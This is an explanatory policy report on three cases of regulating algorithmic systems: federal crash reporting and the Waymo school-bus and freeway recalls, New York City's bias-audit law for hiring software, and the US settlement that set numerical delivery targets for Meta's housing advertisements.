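Most of what NHTSA knows about driverless-car crashes comes from reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order 2021-01. Companies must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers serious crashes with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises.

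NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is hit while walking or cycling. They no longer have to report a minor crash involving a driverless car if they expect the damage to cost less than $1,000. They also no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a car was towed away. The changes hardly affect comparisons based on injuries, but NHTSA will now see fewer minor collisions, which are often the earliest sign of a fault.

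A bigger gap is that the order covers only crashes. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Waymo's two most troubling failures, which involved school buses and closed freeway lanes, became known through other sources.

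### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a news report showed a Waymo in Georgia pulling out of a side street and driving around the front of such a bus, close to the children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning that a fleet that had driven 100 million miles had very probably done the same thing before.

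Waymo had detected a similar event on 22 September. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a conflict between stopping for school buses and not holding up priority vehicles, which Waymo had defined to include school buses. This conflict caused no problems until a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided on 2 December to file a recall. It knew of 12 police citations but no collisions.

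Crash counts could not have revealed that explanation, but NHTSA can demand it. Besides video, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the routes each car had planned, the movements it had predicted for other road users, an explanation of each decision, and every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reasons for it. It also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a violation rate. A company that refuses to answer can be fined $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million. These powers give NHTSA access to developers' reasons and records that NIST doesn't get when it tests face recognition.

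The violations continued after the fault was understood. The Austin school district told Waymo that five incidents had happened after the company assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were loading and unloading. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused.

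An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. The Waymo correctly stopped for the bus, then sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The design let a mistaken person override a correct stop, so a better bus detector might not have helped.

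Five human drivers passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this, and a comparison with human drivers could well favour the company. But a fault in shared software, unlike one driver's carelessness, can appear in every car that meets the same situation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was examining occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had validated the fix itself. When the inquiry opened, children had been getting on and off buses around the updated cars for a year.

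### The closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures followed a similar course. On two days in April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure to recognise the zones, or to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The report covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating them on 16 June and started returning them to freeways nine days later.

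The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car used the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's DMV acted at once, barring Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market too, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of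 Incidents* gives the DMV's findings as background to that decision.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. One was for cars that misunderstood police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the update for this problem. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

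When a recall has no remedy yet, the cars' safety depends on restrictions. In May, Waymo had also issued a recall before it had a remedy, for cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded road. Waymo limited driving in bad weather while it worked on a solution, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the eventual remedy. In the freeway case, the state could act faster than the federal agency because Waymo needed a state permit to operate.

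Because of the ban, some passengers will travel with human drivers, who crash much more often than Waymo does on city streets. But a good record on city streets is weak evidence about safety on freeways, where a car that enters a closed lane may hit a road worker at high speed. The DMV was right not to wait for a closed-lane incident to cause a collision. None had, so the incidents would not have changed the 82% figure.

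### Who bears the remaining risk

Schoolchildren and road workers were the most exposed to these two failures, and they had not chosen to ride in a driverless car. According to The Robot Report, Waymo's safety chief has said that its cars have a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do. That is reassuring about pedestrians in general, but it doesn't show whether the cars protect all pedestrians equally well.

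The federal crash reports can't show whether self-driving cars put some groups of people at higher risk than others. They distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, but they have no standard field for skin colour or disability, and a victim's age may appear only in the written description. NHTSA did learn that a Waymo had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the agency, the company told it that day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation, but one case can't establish whether children face a higher risk than adults.

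Better forms would not be enough, because the mileage formula requires an impractical number of miles for small groups. Pedestrians account for roughly 18% of American road deaths, so showing that a fleet kills fewer of them takes about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death. If one in a hundred of those victims used a wheelchair, showing the same for wheelchair users would take about 150 billion miles. Waymo would need more than 700 years to drive that far at its mid-2026 pace.

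Researchers have instead tested the software that finds people in camera images. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern sorted pedestrians in American street scenes by skin tone (*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, 2019). Standard detectors did about five percentage points worse on darker-skinned people, and neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the gap. Li, Chen and colleagues tried eight detectors on more than 8,000 images (*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, 2023). Detection rates were nearly 20 percentage points lower for children than for adults, and 7.5 points lower for people with dark skin than for those with light skin. The rates for men and women differed by only about one point. The revised version emphasizes the gap for children, who take up less of the picture.

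Wheelchair users have had less attention. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, has described testing several driving models in simulation with a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models drove into her. After training on more images of wheelchairs, they did so with greater confidence, presumably because most people in those images moved forwards. This is one researcher's account of an unusual case, but it illustrates why more data doesn't always help the people who differ most from the average.

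None of these tests involved Waymo's software. A robotaxi's cameras capture many successive images of a pedestrian, and Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and depends much less on skin colour. The gaps may therefore be much smaller on the road, or absent. NHTSA could find out by asking Waymo how far away its cars detect children, wheelchair users and people with dark skin, by day and at night, which would be no more detailed than the agency's request about school buses.

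Track tests could also help show how well self-driving cars detect different kinds of pedestrians. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested automatic emergency braking in three ordinary cars with a dummy pedestrian. Two of the cars hit the dummy in most runs, and one of them did not slow down at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. NHTSA's 2024 standard for emergency braking includes a test with a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind parked cars, but none with a dummy in a wheelchair.

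## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

New York City makes employers publish comparisons of how hiring software treats different groups, which federal crash reports on self-driving cars lack. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021 and the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has compared the results by sex and race within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes and enforces the detailed rules, but the city does none of the testing itself.

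### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion. It defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes a test for disparate impact. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. Such a tool is covered only if the employer uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers.

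An employer needs an audit if it bases 40% of its hiring decision on a model's score and 30% on each of two interviews. It doesn't need one if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the interviewers, even though the software may be identical. The employer decides which description fits its hiring process.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the auditor doesn't need a licence, and the company can pay for the audit. The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to ask for another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one.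 Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor divides it by the rate for the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor makes this calculation by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. DCWP's rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, and these are five of the example's 14 combined groups.

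| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The lowest ratio is for a group of 17 people, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here, but the employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

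Many tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose the threshold. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers use the median as their threshold. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews. The ratio for interviews is 0.33, which would not appear in the published audit.

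People usually judge impact ratios against 0.8, a threshold from the four-fifths rule in guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal civil rights law in the workplace, as calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

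An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may therefore have done nothing illegal, since the gap may be due to chance or to a genuine requirement of the job. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 could still be liable. For example, if 10,000 people apply from each of two groups and the selection rates are 50% and 42.5%, chance can't explain the difference.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others. A different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's ban on discrimination. Federal enforcement has become less likely. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the law on disparate impact. Burrows regards that law as one of the few existing ways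 to hold employers accountable for these tools.

### Pooled, missing and invented data

Vendors sell the same tool to many employers, and the rule lets those employers share an audit based on their combined data. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but the rule sets no minimum for their share of the total. Combining the data can hide or even reverse a gap between demographic groups at an individual employer.

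| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.00 |

Each employer selects women at three quarters of the rate for men, but the pooled audit shows men as the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.63, because most of the women applied to the employer that accepts most of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Separate figures for each employer would reveal the problem, but the rule doesn't require them. The same reversal can happen within one company if the auditor combines jobs that are easy to get with jobs that are hard to get.

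Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that included identical results, probably because the reports drew on the same analyses. A JetBlue applicant who read such a report would learn little about how the tool affected JetBlue's applicants.

Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x more applicants are of unknown race. If all of those belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

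s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

In DCWP's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. The reported impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but by this method it could be from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to real audits, 83% of which lacked information on some applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

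An employer without enough records of its own can use test data. Sixteen per cent of the audit reports in the study used test data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results can't show anything about how the tool treats real people.

### What a bias audit leaves out

An auditor doesn't have to check whether a tool picks good workers. A program that scored applicants at random would do very well in a large bias audit, because every group would have an impact ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the app was equally wrong about everyone, its impact ratios would also be close to 1.

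The auditor also doesn't have to find out what the developer trained the tool to predict, or whether people with high scores later do the job well. DCWP's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit". If the developer trained such a tool on the ratings of managers who favoured people like themselves, the impact ratios might show a gap but would not identify the cause. The auditor doesn't have to look for a less discriminatory alternative either.

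The required comparisons cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Software that marks down applicants for an unusual voice might reject most people with a speech impairment, and the audit wouldn't count them. The comparisons also omit age, the subject of the best-known American case of algorithmic hiring discrimination. In 2023 a tutoring company settled a suit in which the EEOC alleged that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A comparison of men and women might have shown little, since the software allegedly turned away older applicants of both sexes.

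The audit data don't include people who never apply. If 1,000 men and ten women apply and the tool selects half of each, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the advertisement reached mostly men or a long online test put women off applying. The rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so it doesn't cover software that searches for people to invite to apply.

### How few employers publish audits

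Wright and colleagues looked for published audits in autumn 2023. They asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. After further checks, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check such claims, so Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance". One company said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers doing the same, even without enforcement.

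Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. But employers have a strong reason to publish only favourable audits, since an unfavourable one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website.

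Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, from July 2023 to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all of that software.

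### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. The Comptroller's staff found one reason by calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about such tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

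Rejected applicants usually don't know how much weight the employer gave a tool's score, so they can't tell whether the law covered the tool. Better telephone routing would not solve this larger problem.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so reviewing them could not have identified employers that had published nothing.

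A few months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits. DCWP promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It would not commit to studying why complaints were so rare, looking for violations that nobody had reported, or fully investigating the 17 potential violations. DCWP argued that there was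 no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this argument is weak because the agency waits for complaints and gets one a year.

The city has since put more resources into enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission when it brought the Rite Aid case, became DCWP commissioner in 2026. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within DCWP to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. Neither the bill nor the law changes what a bias audit must contain.

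### Self-assessment in Europe and Colorado's retreat

The European Union's AI Act covers more of a hiring tool's design than New York's law does, but it mostly relies on the tool's maker to check compliance. The act classifies software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. This includes software that targets job advertisements, so the act can protect people who never apply. The provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and document the product's design and accuracy. It then assesses the product itself, declares that it meets the requirements, and registers it in an EU database. The act requires an outside body to take part in the assessment of some biometric systems, but not of hiring tools.

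These duties cover the training data and the developer's reasons, which can't be learned from an impact ratio. But the evidence stays mostly with the provider unless an authority asks for it, and the act doesn't make employers publish selection rates by race or sex. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) notes a growing consensus that conflicts of interest can undermine a company's assessment of itself. Because of the 2026 delay, the requirements for hiring tools will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

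Colorado passed a law in 2024 that was closer to the European approach. It would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to assess the impact of their tools every year. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new version replaces the general duty of care and the impact assessments with notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions, and a chance to correct errors and ask for human review.

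Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer can therefore break the law if its tool produces discriminatory results, whereas Local Law 144 penalises a New York employer only for failing to measure bias, publish the findings or give notice.

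### Making private auditors accountable

Despite these results, there is a good case for compulsory private audits. A city agency with no data scientists can't test hundreds of hiring tools, and employers already have the applicants' records. Companies also pay for the audits, as they do for financial audits. New York's law has produced the only large public collection of bias audit results, which the law's critics needed to find the flaws.

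Lam and colleagues want AI audits to work more like financial audits. An auditor would judge a system against public criteria that leave little room for interpretation, reach a clear verdict and publish at least part of the results. Auditors would need standard training and accreditation. Other possible safeguards include making auditors legally liable for false assurances, barring them from selling other services to the same client, and having the government choose them. Several of the researchers work for BABL AI, which sells audits under Local Law 144 and would benefit from a bigger market, but most of these safeguards would also restrict it.

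They prefer audits in which the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the evidence, because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them critically. They concede that testing by the auditor protects better against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping seems the greater danger in New York, where auditors have already accepted randomly generated scores as evidence.

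Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all audits on a public website, so that a failure to register would be visible without a complaint. They would also give auditors more access to the systems, add age, disability and pregnancy to the comparisons, and require figures for the whole range of scores, which could reveal a gap at the threshold an employer actually uses. A clear verdict would need official guidelines, because some auditors already write their own. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

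Accreditation would do little to reduce auditors' dependence on their clients. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution control that found third-party auditors reporting false data. One of the studies, an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013), took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their emissions. New York could try something similar by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

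## The numerical target set for Facebook's housing advertisements

New York City makes employers measure the gaps in their hiring software but does not limit them. In 2022 the US Justice Department reached a settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that limited how much the people shown a housing advertisement could differ from the people the advertiser wanted to reach. Meta had to build a system that met numerical targets, but it could decide how the system worked.

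### How an advertisement finds its audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults in Cleveland, and a budget. The budget usually pays for reaching only some of those people, and Meta's delivery algorithm decides which ones. Whenever there is a chance to show one of them an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner:

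total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally leave the bidding to Meta and never see the individual bids.

Suppose a landlord wants to reach both White and Black users, and bids $10 per click for an advertisement with a quality score of zero. If the model predicts that 2% of White users and 1.5% of Black users will click, the advertisement is worth 20 cents in an auction for a White user and 15 cents in an auction for a Black user. If the best competing advertisement is worth 18 cents in both auctions, the half-point difference in predictions means that White users see the landlord's advertisement and Black users never do.

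Journalists and researchers had already shown that advertisers could exclude people by race. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) studied who sees advertisements when advertisers exclude nobody. The researchers ran paired advertisements to separate the platform's influence from the advertiser's. If two advertisements have the same target audience but reach different people, the targeting cannot be the reason. Delivery was skewed by sex and race even with highly inclusive targeting, and the advertisement's budget and content both contributed significantly.

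The model uses an advertisement's content to predict who will find it relevant. The budget also affects who sees the advertisement, because some people cost more to reach. If other advertisers pay extra to reach women, for example, a small budget will mostly buy views by men, even if the model predicts that both sexes will be equally interested.

### What the settlement measured

The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Meta, charged it with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022. A federal court approved the settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also stopped using a tool that found people similar to a housing advertiser's existing customers, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers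 targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing.

These changes dealt with targeting. For delivery, the settlement required a new system and a way to measure its results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) sets out the measurement method. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that sees the housing advertisement. Both are measured in impressions, and an impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person.

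For each group g, let e_g be its share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received from any advertiser in those 30 days. A person who saw 900 advertisements therefore counts three times as much as one who saw 300. Let d_g be the group's share of the housing advertisement's own impressions. The settlement defines variance, which here does not have its usual statistical meaning, as

variance = ½ × Σ |e_g − d_g|.

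This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. In an invented example, the variance by race is 10%:

| Group | Share of eligible audience's impressions | Share of the advertisement's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| African American | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 18% | 16% | 2 points |
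| Other | 7% | 7% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, and half of that is 10, so an advertisement like this would just meet the looser of the settlement's two limits, 10% and 5%. A limit on total variance gives weak protection to a small group. In this example, African American users received 40% fewer impressions than their share of the eligible audience would suggest, and an impact ratio calculated from the same figures would be only 0.51.

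The settlement required Meta to keep only a certain percentage of housing advertisements within the limits, and calls this percentage coverage. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, the share within the 10% limit for race had to reach 69.7% by the end of April, 74.0% by the end of August and 80.1% by the end of December. The December targets then applied for the rest of the settlement.

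The lawsuit alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets covered only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta could have met every target even if its algorithm steered advertisements for flats away from parents or disabled people.

### The Variance Reduction System

Meta called its solution the Variance Reduction System. It works in a loop:

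1. The advertiser declares that an advertisement is about housing. Meta also looks for housing advertisements without this label and refuses to run them.
2. Meta draws a sample of about 6,000 people from the eligible audience and calculates each group's share of their recent impressions.
3. Once the advertisement is running, the system regularly counts its impressions by group and calculates the variance.
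4. Before an auction, a machine-learning module takes the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the advertisement. It then raises or lowers the bid, whichever it predicts will reduce the variance.
5. The new bid goes into the auction, and later counts show whether the gap has narrowed.

In the landlord's case, raising the bid for a Black user from $10 to $12.50 would make the advertisement worth 18.75 cents, enough to beat the rival's 18 cents. The prediction would still be 1.5%, because Meta offsets the skewed prediction by changing the bid and does not fix the model that makes it.

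The module does not receive anyone's sex or race. It has to rely on patterns in the numerical summary that go along with them. But Meta needs to know the make-up of the whole audience to calculate the variance. It takes sex from users' profiles and leaves out people who have not stated it. Meta's user database contains no information on race, so the company estimates it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with the area where they live:

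P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ K,

where K is the sum of the same product over all races. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a certain postcode. For someone with that surname who lives there, the probability of being Black is 0.4 × 3 ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is at least 50%, so it would count this person as Black.

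One in three such people would be White. Mistakes like this tend to make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. A higher cut-off reduces the errors but leaves more people unclassified. When Guidehouse tried a 60% cut-off on artificial data, the share of advertisements within the 10% limit for race rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, but the share within the 5% limit fell from 54.1% to 52.2%. Noise in Meta's calculation may explain part of these changes, but each was about two percentage points, which is more than the margin by which Meta met one of its targets in early 2024.

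Meta deliberately adds random noise to the count of impressions for each group, a technique called differential privacy, and uses only the altered counts. If the system kept exact counts, someone could work out a person's estimated race by comparing the counts before and after that person saw the advertisement. If the noise adds six impressions to a group's count, the group's share changes by about two percentage points for an advertisement with 300 impressions, but hardly at all for one with 30,000.

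Imana and colleagues question whether this protection justifies its drawbacks. The method for estimating race is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. The noise also makes outside checks harder, since Meta could blame it for any discrepancy a tester finds.

### What the reviewer checked

Every four months, Meta had to send a compliance report to Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department accepted it. The court supervised the settlement and had the final say in disputes over the information Meta provided, according to Khan and Levin (2022).

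Guidehouse verified that Meta met the targets in the first period, which ended in April 2023, and in the next four. The table shows results from its June 2024 and October 2024 reports for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

| Limit on variance | Required share of advertisements | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
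| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, one of them by only 1.3 percentage points. In the later period, about one in six housing advertisements still had a variance by race above 10%. Meta did not have to limit how far these advertisements exceeded 10%, so a variance of 60% counted the same as one of 11%.

Guidehouse recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each advertisement and got exactly the same percentages. This confirmed the arithmetic but not the totals themselves, because Guidehouse had no data on individual users and placed no test advertisements. To check earlier steps in the calculation, Guidehouse invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements, had Meta run its sampling and race estimation on them, and compared Meta's results with its own.

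These checks were still useful. Guidehouse reported that Meta had left some advertisements out of its figures for early 2024 because they carried a second label, such as employment. It also reported that a software fault had made some samples of users too small. When Guidehouse recalculated the results with the missing advertisements, Meta still passed. For the summer of 2024, Guidehouse treated every advertisement with doubtful data as a failure, which lowered the share within the 10% limit for race from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

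### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system with black-box access, by buying advertisements like any other customer. Meta tells advertisers where their viewers live but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They built audiences of 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They took the Black voters from some media markets and the White voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from their location.

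The researchers ran each advertisement twice for 24 hours on a budget of $20, once labelled as housing, which should switch the system on, and once without a label. The advertisements were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would break Meta's rules. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. The researchers ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

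The system clearly reduced the skew by race. In the race tests, all 18 advertisements without the housing label had a variance above 10%. With the label, all 18 were below 10% and 15 were below 5%. There was less skew by sex to correct, since 15 of the 18 unlabelled advertisements in the sex tests were already below 5%.

The researchers could not see the eligible audience's impressions, so they used the average audience of the labelled advertisements as their baseline. This could make the system look better than it is, because it compares those advertisements with their own average. But the average audience was 42% Black, and about 43% of the people Meta matched to accounts were Black, so the baseline seems reasonable.

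The Justice Department obtained this change without specifying how the model should predict clicks or which inputs it should use. It needed to know only the make-up of the audience before and after the ads were delivered. A regulator can therefore use a numerical target to change the effects of a system whose design it has never examined, whereas a duty to publish figures may not change them.

Meta also voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested the extended system with the hair-product advertisement on three audiences. With the housing label, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not much below the 60% to 65% without any label. This small test of one advertisement suggests that the binding target mattered as much as the technology.

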